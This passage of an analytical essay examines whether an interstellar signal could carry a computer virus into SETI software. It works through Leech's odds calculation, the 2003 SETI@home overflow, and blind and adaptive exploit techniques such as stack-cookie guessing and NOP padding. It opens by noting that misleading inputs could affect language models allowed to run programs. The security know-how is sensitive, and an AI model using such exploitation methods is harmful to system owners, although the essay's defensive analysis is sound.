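A sender could therefore fool a classifier into ranking a signal too high or too low, which would waste an analyst's time or hide the signal. A wrong score does not by itself give the sender control of a computer. Croft reports that language models are starting to help sort candidates. These models need more care if people let them run programs or change files, because a misleading input could then affect those programs and files as well as the ranking.

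### Flaws in file libraries

HDF5 is a complicated format, and the library that reads it could easily contain a flaw like the toy decoder's. To trigger such a flaw, a file must have the right wrong numbers in its header. A signal cannot put them there. In Breakthrough Listen's usual raw files from Green Bank, every block contains 524,288 time steps for 64 channels, with 4 bytes for each step and channel. That makes

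524,288 × 64 × 4 = 134,217,728 bytes,

whether the telescope is pointing at empty sky, a pulsar or a hostile transmitter.

A transmitter can't set a target's name either, because the name comes from the observers' own records. Some names affect what the software does, though. If a name contains the letters DIAG, for "diagnostic", Breakthrough Listen's software keeps the raw data instead of deleting them.

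Compression gives the sender a little more influence, since the length of a compressed file depends on its contents. But the observatory's software compresses the data, and a correct compressor writes only valid files. Triggering the flaw behind BLASTPASS required an invalid set of code lengths, which NSO had to construct on purpose. A telescope's software would not produce one, however strange the signal. This argument does not cover flaws that a valid but very unusual file can trigger, and it assumes that the software writing the file has no bugs.

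These limits apply only to a sender who acts through the antenna. A person on Earth who forged an HDF5 file, or altered a real one, could put anything in the header. Breakthrough Listen's first large release offered 94,534 files for public download, and anyone who opened a forged copy would be exposed to every flaw in the library. Astronomers therefore have good reason to fix these flaws, mainly because of human attackers.

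### Where a signal might affect more than the values

In an interview for io9's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?*, Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student working on SETI at Berkeley, said that the SETI software never executed or decoded its input, but also did not check it as rigorously as an internet application might. A sender with very deep knowledge of the software and computers might be able to overflow a buffer. Siemion thought such a sender would do better to attack satellite receivers or mobile phones, which is hard to dispute, since both are built to decode what they receive.

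The most obvious weakness is the number of hits. The observatory fixes the size of a spectrogram but can't know how many tones the search will find in it. A program that reserves memory for a million hits and doesn't check the total would overflow that memory if a signal produced more. The sender would not need to know the limit to cause a crash. Taking control of the program would be much harder, because the extra data would be frequencies and strengths in the program's own format.

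Interference from human transmitters constantly exercises this part of the software. Croft puts the number of interfering signals in the largest searches at hundreds of millions, and the analysis stage of *SETI@home* had to process about 12 billion detections. Like a crude fuzzer, this interference would probably have exposed a limit that was easy to exceed, but it might not trigger a flaw that depended on a rare combination of hits, just as fuzzers missed the WebP flaw.

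Some telescopes also save an extra recording whenever they detect a possible signal. *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (Czech, MacMahon and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system on a South African telescope with 64 antennas. When the system detects a tone, it saves a "stamp", a piece of the raw voltage data that covers the signal's frequencies. The signal therefore affects whether the software creates a file and, presumably, how large that file is. But the search accepts tones that drift by at most 10 hertz per second, and each observation lasts 290 seconds, so a tone can move by at most 2,900 hertz. The operators can also limit the number of stamps. A hostile sender might fill the disks faster than usual, but would have little control over the structure of the files.

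Lebofsky and colleagues report a mistake involving file headers. To write data faster, their software padded each header with zeros until its length was a multiple of 512 bytes. Many existing programs expected the samples to begin immediately after the last line of the header, so they could not read these files correctly. The team first used a script to remove the padding, and later changed its programs to handle files with or without it.

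Suppose a header has 80 lines of 80 bytes each, or 6,400 bytes. The next multiple of 512 is 6,656, so the software adds 256 zeros. An older program that did not skip these zeros would start and stop reading samples 256 bytes too early, then look for the next header in the last 256 bytes of the samples. Those bytes come from the sky and have room for three header lines, one of which could give a length.

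LangSec researchers warn about this kind of disagreement between two parsers, and it could in principle let a transmitter write part of a header. Lebofsky and colleagues do not describe it as a security problem, and it would be almost useless to a distant sender. Three header lines contain 240 bytes, and the sender would have to get the important bytes exactly right even though receiver noise would alter many of the 240. The sender would also have to know the receiver's gain, when each sample began and where each block ended. The older program would most likely find noise where the header should be and stop with an error.

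### A real flaw in SETI@home

SETI software has had at least one serious buffer overflow. *Seti@home information leakage and remote compromise* (Wever, 2003) showed that an attacker could use it to take over the computers of volunteers running the SETI@home screensaver. At the time, the project's website said the screensaver was "much safer than the browser you're running right now". The project had more than 4 million registered users, over half a million of them active.

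The flaw was in the code that handled replies from the project's server. If a reply contained an overly long line of text, the program wrote past the end of a buffer, and an attacker could replace the return address. Wever published a working exploit for some Linux versions. The attacker first had to redirect the volunteer's connection to another computer or control a machine it passed through.

Wever found the flaw in December 2002 and made it public the following April. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security flaws, confirmed the danger in *SETI@home client vulnerable to buffer overflow* (2003) and said the project had released a corrected program. FreeBSD's *seti@home remotely exploitable buffer overflow* (2004) lists all versions before 3.0.8 as affected.

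A transmitter in space could not have used this flaw. The telescope data reached volunteers inside replies from Berkeley's server, but the fault was in how the program read the server's text, which the signal did not affect. An attacker on Earth could have done far more. Wever noticed, but did not test, an apparent overflow in Berkeley's main server, and warned that anyone who took over that server could attack every volunteer from there. Siemion later told io9 that competent security professionals had thoroughly vetted SETI@home. That may have been true by then, but in 2002 the program had a common programming error in the part most exposed to the internet.

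### Whether averaging destroys a message

In reply to Carrigan in 2003, Seth Shostak compared the averaging in radio searches to a "microbe filter". He repeated the argument in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet* (2018), writing that averaging would turn any message into "digital goo".

This describes the usual search for narrow tones well. In the Breakthrough Listen files made for that search, each number is the total power in a band about 3 hertz wide over about 18 seconds. A message sent at 1,000 bits per second would deliver 18,000 bits in that time, and nobody could recover them from a few totals. Squaring the values also discards the wave's phase, its position within each cycle, which many human transmitters use to carry data.

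But the same software makes another version of the data for finding pulsars, with a new total every 349 millionths of a second. A sender who switched a transmitter on and off at that rate could get about 2,860 bits per second into the file, enough to deliver the 43 bytes of the DNA exploit in an eighth of a second. The signal would need to stand out from the noise of a band 366,000 hertz wide in a fraction of a millisecond. By a rough calculation, that would take at least tens of thousands of times the power of the faintest steady tone the main search can find.

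Even then, each bit would be in the file only as a larger or smaller number in a grid. No program in the search would collect these numbers into bytes and process them as a picture or a document. Shostak is therefore right that today's searches are safe from hidden messages, partly because of averaging, but more generally because the software measures the signal without decoding it.

Some projects store or share unaveraged data. *SETI@home* sent time-domain data, the sequence of samples before any averaging, to more than 100,000 home computers. Breakthrough Listen keeps raw voltages for selected targets, including 400 terabytes from one source of repeated radio bursts. *COSMIC* (2023) describes a system at the Very Large Array in New Mexico that records the digitized signals before searching them.

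The stamps from MeerKAT, the South African telescope, are a particularly clear exception because the system makes them automatically. They contain raw voltages from every antenna, so they preserve the phase. Each stamp covers only the frequencies around a detection and would miss most of a message spread over a wide band. But a sender could place a slow message right beside a strong, steady tone. The tone would trigger a recording that included the message before any person had looked at the signal.

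Some archives of promising signals would not help to recover a message. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) describes a search with the Allen Telescope Array in California that would generate about 3.7 petabytes a year if it kept everything. The project deletes each night's spectrograms unless they contain a possible signal, in which case it saves the whole session permanently. The saved spectrograms are already averaged, so they could show that a signal existed without preserving a fast message in it.

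Shostak conceded in *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses* that the argument was weaker for optical searches, which look for flashes of laser light and could quite easily record a series of ones and zeros. In an example from Centauri Dreams, the sender varies both the length of each pulse and the gap before the next one. Four possible lengths carry 2 bits and 256 possible gaps carry 8, so each pulse carries 10 bits. At ten pulses per second in each of 20 colors, the signal would deliver 2,000 bits per second. Existing detectors could pick up the variation in the gaps.

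The larger problem is that Shostak's reply covers only the search that first finds a signal. If astronomers confirmed an artificial tone, they would point large telescopes at it and record the voltages without averaging to find out whether it carried information. According to Cooper, the draft principles that Garrett is helping to revise call for recording and securely storing all data bearing on a detection, as far as practicable.

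Those recordings would still be safe to store, because the observatory would write the headers and set the lengths. That changes once engineers demodulate the signal and open the resulting bits with existing software, because the program will then read headers, lengths and structure chosen by the sender.

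## What a distant sender would have to know about the receiving computer

Once engineers open a signal's bits with existing software, the sender controls that software's input, as NSO did when it attacked iPhones. But unlike NSO, a distant sender has not studied the program that will read the data. Carrigan's critics thought this ignorance was enough protection, and in December 2005 Leech estimated that a blind attack would have a chance of about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁸ of succeeding per attempt.

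The arithmetic is off by a factor of about 10⁷³, but an error of that size hardly matters at this scale. The assumption that the sender has to guess every byte of the attack program matters more, because it accounts for nearly all of the improbability.

### Leech's calculation

Leech starts with assumptions that favor the sender. Both sides have antennas as large as the 305-meter dish at Arecibo, the link carries about 10 kilobytes per second, and the astronomers track the source precisely and record every bit. The sender has worked out from our television and radio that our computers are binary, group their bits in eights and use addresses of about 32 bits. The sender also expects our programmers to make the mistake that causes buffer overflows, presumably because its own programmers have made it. Leech also assumes that the astronomers run their software with full administrator rights.

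The sender must then guess the layout of the stack. To replace a return address, an attacker has to know how far it is from the buffer and what lies in between. Both depend on the program, the compiler and the processor. Leech supposes, for the sake of argument, that there are 10⁸ possible layouts. Each trial is 256 to 4,096 bytes long and takes 0.026 to 0.4 seconds to send, so trying every layout would take from a month to well over a year.

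The sender must also guess the address to put there, which has to lead into the buffer. Leech allows 64 possible regions for the top of the stack and about 10⁷ addresses within each, and rounds the product up to 10⁹. The sender has to get the layout and the address right in the same trial, so the numbers multiply:

10⁸ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁷ trials.

With the shortest trials, these take 10¹⁷ × 0.0256 seconds, or about 80 million years. With the longest they take 1.3 billion.

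Finally, the buffer has to contain a working virus. Leech wrote a short program that fills a disk with random data, estimated that a skilled programmer could fit it into 400 bytes, and allowed another 400 for the code that spreads it to other computers. Leech estimates that there are roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 800 bytes and guesses that 10⁹ of them would work as a virus. The chance that a random sequence works would then be one in 10¹⁹⁹¹. Multiplying this by the earlier chance of one in 10¹⁷ gives one in 10²⁰⁰⁸.

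The mistake is in the number of sequences. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁸⁰⁰ = 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 800 bytes, which is about 10¹⁹²⁷. Leech's other assumptions then give

(10⁹ / 10¹⁹²⁷) × 10⁻¹⁷ = 10⁻¹⁹³⁵.

This total covers a single computer. To spread, the virus would also have to use our network protocols, which Leech thinks are at least as hard to guess as the processor. Leech lists eleven other network designs that people have used, such as Chaosnet and DECnet, but does not include this step in the total.

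Leech's calculation covers only taking control, but the SETI League's press release claimed that aliens would be unable to trigger a buffer overflow at all. If a program has the flaw and the signal's data can reach it, an overlong message could overflow the buffer on the first attempt, and the program would probably crash, without the sender having to make any of the three guesses.

### The same guesses in bits

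These unknowns are easier to compare in bits, where one bit is one yes-or-no question that the sender can't answer. Each additional bit halves the chance of guessing right, so with *n* bits unknown the chance is 1 in 2ⁿ. The bits for independent unknowns can be added to get the total.

The 800-byte payload contains 6,400 bits. Since 10⁹ different payloads would work, and 10⁹ is about 2³⁰, the sender has to get about 6,370 bits right. The layout adds 27 bits and the address 30. The payload therefore makes up 99 percent of the total, and the layout and address, which Leech spends most of the article on, make up the rest.

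The table gives search times as the unknowns are removed one at a time. These times are for Leech's shortest trials and cover the whole search, so a sender would succeed in half the time on average.

| What the sender still has to guess | Bits | Trials | Time at 10 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload, layout and address | 6,427 | 10¹⁹³⁵ | About 10¹⁹²⁶ years |
| Layout and address | 57 | 10¹⁷ | 80 million years |
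| Address | 30 | 10⁹ | Ten months |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | A fraction of a second |

The sender has to know the target's instruction set, and how its operating system lets a program write to a disk or use the network, to get from the first row to the second. The third row requires knowing the exact compiled program. The last row is possible if the file can compute the addresses after it arrives, as FORCEDENTRY did, but designing such a file requires studying the decoder even more closely.

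The 6,370 bits are an overestimate, because many more than 10⁹ sequences would work. Leech mentions Slammer, a worm of only 376 bytes that spread across the internet. An 800-byte payload that began with such a worm could contain anything in the other 424 bytes, so that worm alone would have 2³³⁹² working versions. A sender would have to guess 3,008 bits correctly to produce Slammer by chance. The exploit that Ney and colleagues wrote in DNA was 43 bytes, or 344 bits. A clever sender might also guess the design of the whole instruction set, which could take fewer bits than guessing each byte separately.

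None of this makes the blind attack feasible. At Leech's rate, a sender can make about 39 attempts per second, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ in a billion years, which is enough to cover 60 bits. In *What Do You Say to An Extraterrestrial?*, Shostak estimates that microwaves could carry a megabyte per second between the stars and infrared light a gigabyte. The infrared link is 100,000 times faster than Leech's, but this adds only 17 bits. The sender therefore can't cover much more than 77 bits, which is far too few whether the payload is 344 bits or 6,370.

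The faster link matters a great deal once the sender knows the instruction set. At a gigabyte per second, the 80 million years in the second row become about 800 years, and the ten months in the third become four minutes. Leech's conclusion is right for a sender who knows almost nothing about our computers, but it is no reason to feel safe from one who has learned how they work.

### A billion crashes

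The ten months also depend on how the receiving computer behaves. It must have a flaw that the signal's data can reach, restart after every crash, and resume reading the signal where it stopped.

Unlike with the other three unknowns, the sender can't make up for a missing flaw with more attempts, because every attempt will fail if the decoder has no usable flaw. If there is one chance in 100 that it has one, this adds about 7 bits to the odds against a single attempt. Leech's calculation assumes the flaw exists, which is generous to the sender when the software only measures samples.

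Few programs could crash and restart 39 times a second. Android takes about three seconds to restart a crashed media decoder, and at that rate a billion trials would take 95 years. A single telescope also can't observe most sources for part of each day. If the source is above the horizon for 12 hours a day, the ten months needed at 39 trials a second would become 20.

The people at the telescope are probably a bigger obstacle. They would investigate the first few crashes long before the billionth. They would also notice that the recording contained 256 gigabytes of nearly identical blocks in which one number kept changing, even if they misunderstood the pattern's purpose.

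Leech's trials are also less efficient than they could be. Since the 1990s, attackers who don't know exactly where the return address is have repeated their guess at the payload's address across the whole area. They have also put a long run of do-nothing instructions in front of the payload, so that any address within the run leads to it. With 3,000 bytes of this padding, a search of 10⁹ addresses takes about 330,000 trials, or less than two days at Leech's rate. This worked on many computers in 2005. Most current machines don't execute instructions in a data region, so the padding no longer helps.

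### What our broadcasts reveal

Leech admits it is "a bit of a stretch" to suppose that aliens could learn about bytes from our television. How much they could learn depends first on which of our signals they can receive.

Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away our own best telescopes, including one now under construction, could detect the Earth's transmissions in an hour of observing:

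| Transmission | Greatest distance in light-years |
|---|---|
| Radar for studying planets and asteroids | 12,000 |
| NASA's Deep Space Network, which sends commands to spacecraft | 65 |
| Mobile phone networks (4G) | 4.0 |
| A spacecraft's transmitter, such as Voyager's | 0.97 |

The transmissions that reach farthest contain the least information about computers. Planetary radar is a beam bounced off planets and asteroids. Sheikh and colleagues assume that the first two signals are only 0.01 hertz wide, and a signal that narrow can change only about once every 100 seconds. Phone networks carry a lot of data, but most of it is encrypted, and the nearest star beyond the Sun, 4.2 light-years away, is just out of their range. Television used to be one of our most detectable signals. According to *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (2023), it no longer adds much to Earth's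 radio leakage because people have moved to cable and the internet, while leakage from phone towers is growing.

The Deep Space Network is the most interesting of these sources because its beams are strong and carry real commands. In *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025) examined 20 years of its schedules. Its transmissions covered about 15 percent of the sky, mostly along the plane in which the planets orbit. An observer positioned to see Earth and Mars line up would have had a 77 percent chance of looking during a transmission. A telescope like the one at Green Bank could detect a typical transmission from about 7 parsecs (23 light-years) away.

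Detecting a transmission is much easier than reading it. Fan and colleagues assume that the observer adds up half an hour of signal, which would blur all the commands together. If the signal carries 1,000 bits per second and each bit must be as clear as they require for a detection, their formula gives a range of 0.6 light-years, about 37 times shorter than the range for detection. Reading the commands from 23 light-years away would take about 1,300 times Green Bank's collecting area. An older civilization might well have built a telescope that large.

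Some of these beams have carried software. In November 2023 a memory chip failed on Voyager 1, and losing the code stored on it made the spacecraft's data unreadable. NASA (2024) reported that its engineers divided the code into sections, found room for them elsewhere in memory and corrected every reference to their old locations. They sent the first section on April 18, 2024. The beam continued past the spacecraft, but Derrick and Isaacson (2023), in *Nearby Stars' Close Encounters with the Brightest Earth Transmissions*, calculated that no transmission to Voyager 1 will reach a star before 2044. Beams meant for other spacecraft had reached only four stars or brown dwarfs by January 2023. An eavesdropper who received the code would have part of a program for a 1970s spacecraft computer.

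Digital broadcasts would be more useful to an attacker. A listener who recovered a television signal could work out how it represents pictures, and so what a decoder accepts as valid input. But the broadcast doesn't include the decoder, so it wouldn't reveal the length of the buffers, the order of the variables or the programmers' mistakes.

In 2003 a Ukrainian radio telescope transmitted a chatbot called Ella, along with other messages, to five stars between 33 and 46 light-years away. The data included source code, according to Vice's *Meet the First Chatbot Sent Into Outer Space*, and the first copy will arrive in April 2036. Ella's programmer thought the code might help the recipients decipher the other messages. It would also show them an example of how humans write programs, but an attack based on it could not reach Earth before about 2069.

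Larger messages would reveal much more. Shostak has suggested transmitting the whole World Wide Web, which would take half a year or less by microwave or two days by infrared laser. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations* proposes sending a language model, compressed to a few gigabytes. The Web contains processor manuals, explanations of past exploits and the complete source code of decoders such as FFmpeg. A recipient who understood it could build working copies of our computers and test attacks on them, as NSO did with iPhones. They would no longer have to guess most of the 6,370 bits. A language model trained on the same material would provide some of this information, but less reliably.

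Hippke and Learned advise that humans should "certainly not transmit any code". This would also protect the sender, but their concern is that code might frighten the recipients, who would face the same problem with our message as we would with theirs.

### How light delay ages the sender's knowledge

Whatever a sender learns about our software is out of date. If the sender is *d* light-years away, our broadcasts take *d* years to arrive and the attack takes another *d* years to come back. The attack therefore reaches software that is newer than the software the sender observed by at least 2*d* years plus the time the sender spent preparing.

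If a sender is 50 light-years away, its information about Earth will be a century old by the time its message reaches us. A message arriving in 2026 would have left in 1976, when the sender could have known only about the Earth of 1926, which had no electronic computers. Leech dates the first widespread references to computers in popular culture to the 1980s. A sender that learned of computers from a 1980 broadcast and replied at once would have to be within 23 light-years for its message to have reached us by 2026. Cooper similarly argues that civilizations hundreds of light-years away could not know what systems our computers run.

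Attacks on software go out of date much faster than this. *Hacking Blind*, by Bittau, Belay and colleagues, compared copies of one version of nginx, a popular web server, from three releases of the same operating system. The source code was identical, but the compiled programs differed in size and starting address, and one contained 206 fragments of the kind the attack used while another contained 323. A one-byte difference can break an exploit that depends on the exact position of such fragments. BLASTPASS, similarly, seemed to work on only a few versions of iOS.

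Other features of computers last much longer. Current Intel processors still run instructions designed in the 1970s, and Leech notes that addresses of roughly 32 bits were common from the 1960s until the article was written. The JBIG2 format was about 20 years old when NSO exploited it. Astronomers might also open a puzzling file with old software if nothing else worked. But electronic computers have existed for less than a century, so there is no record of what survives in software for that long.

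A sender might instead try to predict our software. Some of its features may follow from necessity, and a more advanced civilization could perhaps work out that we would use binary logic and end up making buffer overflows. But much of the rest is convention that people could just as well have settled differently, and intelligence doesn't help much in predicting it. Leech argues that bytes could easily have had 7, 9, 10 or 11 bits, and that they have eight largely because the English alphabet has 26 letters.

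The sender could cover several possibilities by transmitting many versions of the attack. A gigabyte holds 1.25 million 800-byte payloads, but that many can cover every combination of only 20 yes-or-no facts about the receiving computer. A single payload that worked on many kinds of computer would take less data to send but be much harder to write. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who takes the danger more seriously than most, told io9 that a virus becomes less efficient as it becomes more general, and that an alien one would have to be "general to a fantastic degree".

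### Repeating a guess and learning from the result

Attackers who don't know an address can search for it in two ways. The first is blind repetition, in which they send guesses until one works, without finding out what the failed guesses did. Project Zero's attack on the Pixel 9 used this method to find two hidden digits. A distant transmitter could use it too, because it needs no reply. The second is adaptive search, in which attackers use the target's response to each guess to choose the next one. This is far more powerful, but it requires a reply.

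Bittau and colleagues attacked servers without having a copy of the program, and the only feedback they used was whether each request made the server crash. Many servers handle requests in separate worker processes that start as copies of one parent, and when a worker crashes, the parent makes another. The new worker has the same stack cookie (the secret number that guards a return address) and the same memory addresses as the old one.

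The attacker first overflows the buffer by one byte, which replaces the first byte of the cookie with a guess. If the guess is wrong, the worker stops and the connection closes; otherwise the cookie is unchanged and the server keeps running. Finding the byte takes at most 256 attempts, and 128 on average. The attacker keeps the correct byte and moves on to the next, so an eight-byte cookie takes about 1,000 attempts.

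The return address comes next, and the attacker can find it in the same way. On the 64-bit version of Linux that Bittau and colleagues studied, address randomization hid 28 bits. Repeated blind guessing would need 2²⁷ attempts on average, or about 134 million, while adaptive search needed about 640.

The attacker then tries different addresses in the program. Most make it crash, but some make it pause or continue, and these differences reveal what the code at each address does. Eventually the attacker finds enough code fragments to make the server send out its own compiled program, and can then read it instead of guessing.

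Bittau and colleagues automated the method and tried it on three targets:

| Target | Requests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A small server that a colleague had written and kept secret | 1,950 | 5 minutes |
| An old version of the MySQL database with a flawed encryption library | 3,851 | 20 minutes |
| The nginx web server | 2,401 | 1 minute |

The attack was blind only in a limited sense, because Bittau and colleagues knew the processor, the operating system, how to send a request, and that an overlong input would cause an overflow. In Leech's terms, they already had nearly everything needed to write the payload. The method also fails if the server chooses new addresses for the whole program at each restart, because the attacker then loses everything learned so far.

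A one-way sender would have to guess the cookie and the address together. If all 64 bits of the cookie are random, the sender has to guess 92 bits, including 28 for the address, and a complete search at Leech's rate would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ years. The adaptive attacker finds both in under 2,000 attempts. Cookies were not yet universal when Leech wrote, so an overflow that has to get past one is now much harder for a blind sender than the ten-month figure would imply. However, some flaws, including the one in the encryption library, let an attacker skip the cookie.

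Even adaptive search is impractical from another star. The next table gives the time for the longest of the three attacks if the sender waits for each reply. The sender could save time by transmitting all 256 guesses for a byte at once. The last column gives the time for 13 such rounds, one for each byte of an eight-byte cookie and one for each of the five address bytes that have to be found.

| Distance of the sender | Round trip | 3,851 requests, one at a time | 13 rounds of 256 guesses |
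|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | Under 3 hours | About half a minute |
| Voyager 1 | 45 hours | 20 years | 24 days |
| The nearest star | 8.5 years | 33,000 years | 110 years |
| 50 light-years | 100 years | 385,000 years | 1,300 years |

These figures include only the signals' travel time. The server would also have to run for 1,300 years without changing its cookie. A SETI computer doesn't send its results back to the star it is observing, so someone on Earth would have to transmit a powerful signal after each round to report which guesses had caused a crash.

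### A probe inside the solar system

The delay disappears if the sender has a machine nearby. The physicist Ronald Bracewell suggested in 1960 that another civilization might communicate through a probe sent to our solar system. Hippke and Learned list places where people have since proposed looking for one, including orbits around the Earth and the Moon, the Moon's interior and the Kuiper belt beyond Neptune. Nobody has found such a probe, so this case requires assuming that one exists, which a signal from a star does not.

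A probe near the Moon could receive signals from phone networks about 10¹⁶ times more strongly than a listener 4 light-years away. It could track changes in our software and collect our unencrypted transmissions. If it gathered enough to build copies of our computers, it could experiment on them in private and resolve almost all of Leech's unknowns.

A probe could also experiment on the original devices. Phones and satellites respond to signals they receive, which would give the probe the feedback required for adaptive search. It would then be in much the same position as a human attacker with a radio, and would have little reason to go through SETI, where the receivers don't transmit and the software decodes nothing. Siemion made this point about satellite receivers and phones.

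The repair of Voyager 1 shows that a moderate delay matters little to someone who knows the machine. A signal took 22.5 hours to reach the spacecraft, and NASA's engineers waited two days to learn that their first change had worked. They could not physically reach the spacecraft, but they had its documentation and it accepted their commands. An alien probe in the Kuiper belt would be much closer to us than Voyager 1 is, but it would lack documentation for the receiving computer.

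A working computer virus in a signal would be far more likely to come from human attackers than from aliens, since we know human attackers exist. But it would not prove that the signal came from Earth, because a nearby alien probe could also learn how our computers work.

### Why obscurity works here

Leech remarks that the alien hacker is one of the very few threats that "security through obscurity" can handle. Engineers use this phrase, usually with contempt, for relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. The contempt is justified, because attackers can often get a copy of the program and may not even need one. *Hacking Blind* describes an attack that took five minutes to break into a server whose software was secret.

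A distant sender can't study a copy of the receiving computer or probe the computer itself, so in this case obscurity does protect it. The protection also takes no effort to maintain, because our computers are unfamiliar to aliens without our designing them to be, and we could hardly make them familiar. Leech is right that this protection is nearly complete against a blind attack. That would be true even if our decoders were full of flaws, because the sender would have no way to find them.

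A distant sender may know nothing about our software now, but people could change that. Broadcasting the Web would give a sender a copy to study, though the first attack based on it would still arrive decades later and meet newer software. A message that includes instructions for decoding it is a more immediate problem, because programmers who followed them would be building a decoder that the sender had partly designed.

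## Decoders written to the sender's instructions

A sender who describes a format does not have to guess which formats people on Earth use. The description can't go out of date on the way, because programmers write the decoder after the message arrives. The sender therefore knows what the decoder is supposed to do, even without knowing anything about the computer that will run it.

### Why a message might contain programs

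A simple picture needs hardly any description. As the communication systems engineer Brian McConnell explains in *Communicating With Aliens* (2021), an uncompressed picture is just a list of numbers. The recipients only have to guess the number of bits per point, the order of the bits and the width of the picture, and they can see at once whether a guess is right. Hippke and Learned mention a practice message of 1,902,341 bits, or 7 × 359 × 757, which suggests seven black-and-white pictures of 359 by 757 points that a patient person could draw on paper.

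Compressed pictures are much harder to decode. In another essay, *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021), McConnell describes a photograph of the Earth that takes up 27 megabytes uncompressed and 0.4 megabytes as a heavily compressed JPEG. A sender with a slow link would want that saving, but well-compressed data looks random, and the recipients would have almost no chance of guessing the method. The same is true of good error-correcting codes, which the sender needs because the recipients can't ask it to repeat a damaged piece.

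McConnell therefore expects a sender to supply these methods as programs. Programs could also respond to the recipients immediately, without the years signals take to travel. One such program, a simulation of the 1,000 most important bodies in a planetary system, would need less than 100 kilobytes.

The sender could teach its programming language through examples. Recipients who see 1 ? 1 = 2, 1 ? 2 = 3 and 4 ? 0 = 4 can work out that "?" means addition. Similar examples could introduce comparisons, choices between two steps, stored values and reusable functions. Programmers would then write an interpreter, a program that reads instructions in another language and carries them out. McConnell points to CosmicOS, a language of this kind that Paul Fitzpatrick built from the basic symbols 0, 1 and a pair of brackets.

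A little evidence suggests that recipients could follow such a description. In *Testing SETI Message Designs* (2009), one researcher wrote a 75-kilobit message and another deciphered it accurately. But both were human scientists, who share far more with each other than either would with an alien.

A sender who used this method would not need to know our instruction sets, because the interpreter would translate the sender's programs. In Leech's calculation, guessing a payload for an unknown processor made up 99 percent of the difficulty. With an interpreter, the programs would run as intended, so the danger depends on what the interpreter lets them do.

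### Whether reading a message means running its code

Hippke and Learned argue that people who only wanted to read a complex message would still end up running alien code. Their first example is TeX, the standard system for typesetting mathematics. TeX is Turing-complete, meaning that with enough memory it can carry out any calculation a computer can. They conclude that a message written in such a system "is in fact code, and may contain a malicious virus". They make a similar argument about compression. Nobody could carry out billions of decompression steps by hand, so a computer would have to execute steps designed by the sender.

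This argument treats three different situations as one:

| What the decoder does | What the sender controls |
|---|---|
| Follows a fixed method | The contents of the output and, within limits, its size |
| Runs any program the sender supplies, inside its own workspace | Everything in the workspace, and how long the program runs |
| Lets a program escape from the workspace | Other data and programs on the computer |

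Many decompression methods only require the decoder to follow fixed steps. In one of the simplest, the pair "100, 0" means "write the number 0 a hundred times". If each number is one byte, two bytes produce at most 255 bytes of output, so a megabyte produces at most about 128 megabytes. The sender chose the method, but human programmers wrote every instruction the processor executes, and repeating those instructions a billion times gives the sender no new powers. Hippke and Learned's description fits better if the sender supplies the decompressor as a program, but that program still has to escape from its workspace to harm anything else.

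TeX is a better example for these decoders, because it has been used to spread a virus. Checkoway, Shacham and Rescorla wrote the virus, described in *Are Text-Only Data Formats Safe?*, which infected a Windows XP computer when the user typeset a document. The document made TeX save a script in the folder of programs that Windows starts at login. At the next login, the script copied the virus into the user's other TeX documents.

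However, the virus worked because TeX has commands for reading and writing files, and the most common version of TeX for Windows let a document write anywhere. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no flaw in the TeX interpreter. An interpreter for an alien language would have file commands only if its programmers added them.

Checkoway and colleagues also tested 13 websites that typeset whatever visitors submit and could read files on most of them. One site, ScribTeX, let visitors write loops and define new commands, so it still offered universal computation. But every attempt to read its files failed because the operator had confined TeX to an area containing only the files it needed. An endless loop ran for a few seconds before the site stopped it.

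Security research may have encouraged the confusion between computing and escaping. According to *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019), researchers commonly show how general an exploit technique is by proving that it is Turing-complete. Such a proof establishes what attackers can compute once the technique works, but not whether they can break into a particular program.

### A ten-instruction picture format

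Suppose a message describes a picture format with a fixed grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 255, which gives its brightness, and all of them start at 0. A pen begins in the top left corner and obeys ten instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Right | Move the pen one cell to the right |
| Left | Move the pen one cell to the left |
| Up | Move the pen one cell up |
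| Down | Move the pen one cell down |
| Add | Add 1 to the number under the pen |
| Subtract | Subtract 1 from the number under the pen |
| Copy | Put the next number from the message under the pen |
| Begin loop | If the number under the pen is 0, skip to just after the matching End loop |
| End loop | If the number under the pen is not 0, go back to the matching Begin loop |
| Stop | Finish and show the grid |

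A pen that leaves one edge of the grid reappears at the opposite edge. Adding 1 to 255 gives 0, and subtracting 1 from 0 gives 255.

These instructions can do arithmetic. If the number under the pen is 3 and the number to its right is 4, the sequence Begin loop, Subtract, Right, Add, Left, End loop adds the 3 to the 4 one unit at a time, leaving 0 in the first cell and 7 in the second. The logician Corrado Böhm proved in 1964 that moving, changing a cell and looping are enough for any computation, provided the workspace has no limit. This grid is limited to a million cells, but that is enough for some elaborate programs.

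A hostile program in this format could run forever. On an empty grid, the instructions Add, Begin loop, End loop are enough, because the loop repeats until a 1 becomes 0 and nothing changes it. No practical check could identify every endless program in advance, but the interpreter can count the steps and stop after a billion.

The program could also fill the whole grid, though it would still use only a megabyte. It could draw something misleading, such as a false star map or plans for a machine that does something other than the sender promises. People might be harmed if they believed the picture.

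If the interpreter is correct, the program can't open a file, use the network or read any memory outside the grid and the message, because no sequence of the ten instructions refers to those things. It also has no access to the time or the type of computer it is running on, so every correct interpreter will draw the same picture. The program could escape these limits only through a flaw in the interpreter or in the system underneath.

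### Real formats that carry their own decoders

Engineers already use formats like this. *Signaling Compression (SigComp)* (Price and colleagues, 2003) defines a standard for compressing the messages that set up internet calls. The recipient runs a small virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The sender uploads the program for this machine as part of the compressed data (Surtees and West, 2006, *Signaling Compression (SigComp) Users' Guide*). The standard limits the number of steps the program can take, and the machine stops it if it produces more than 65,536 bytes.

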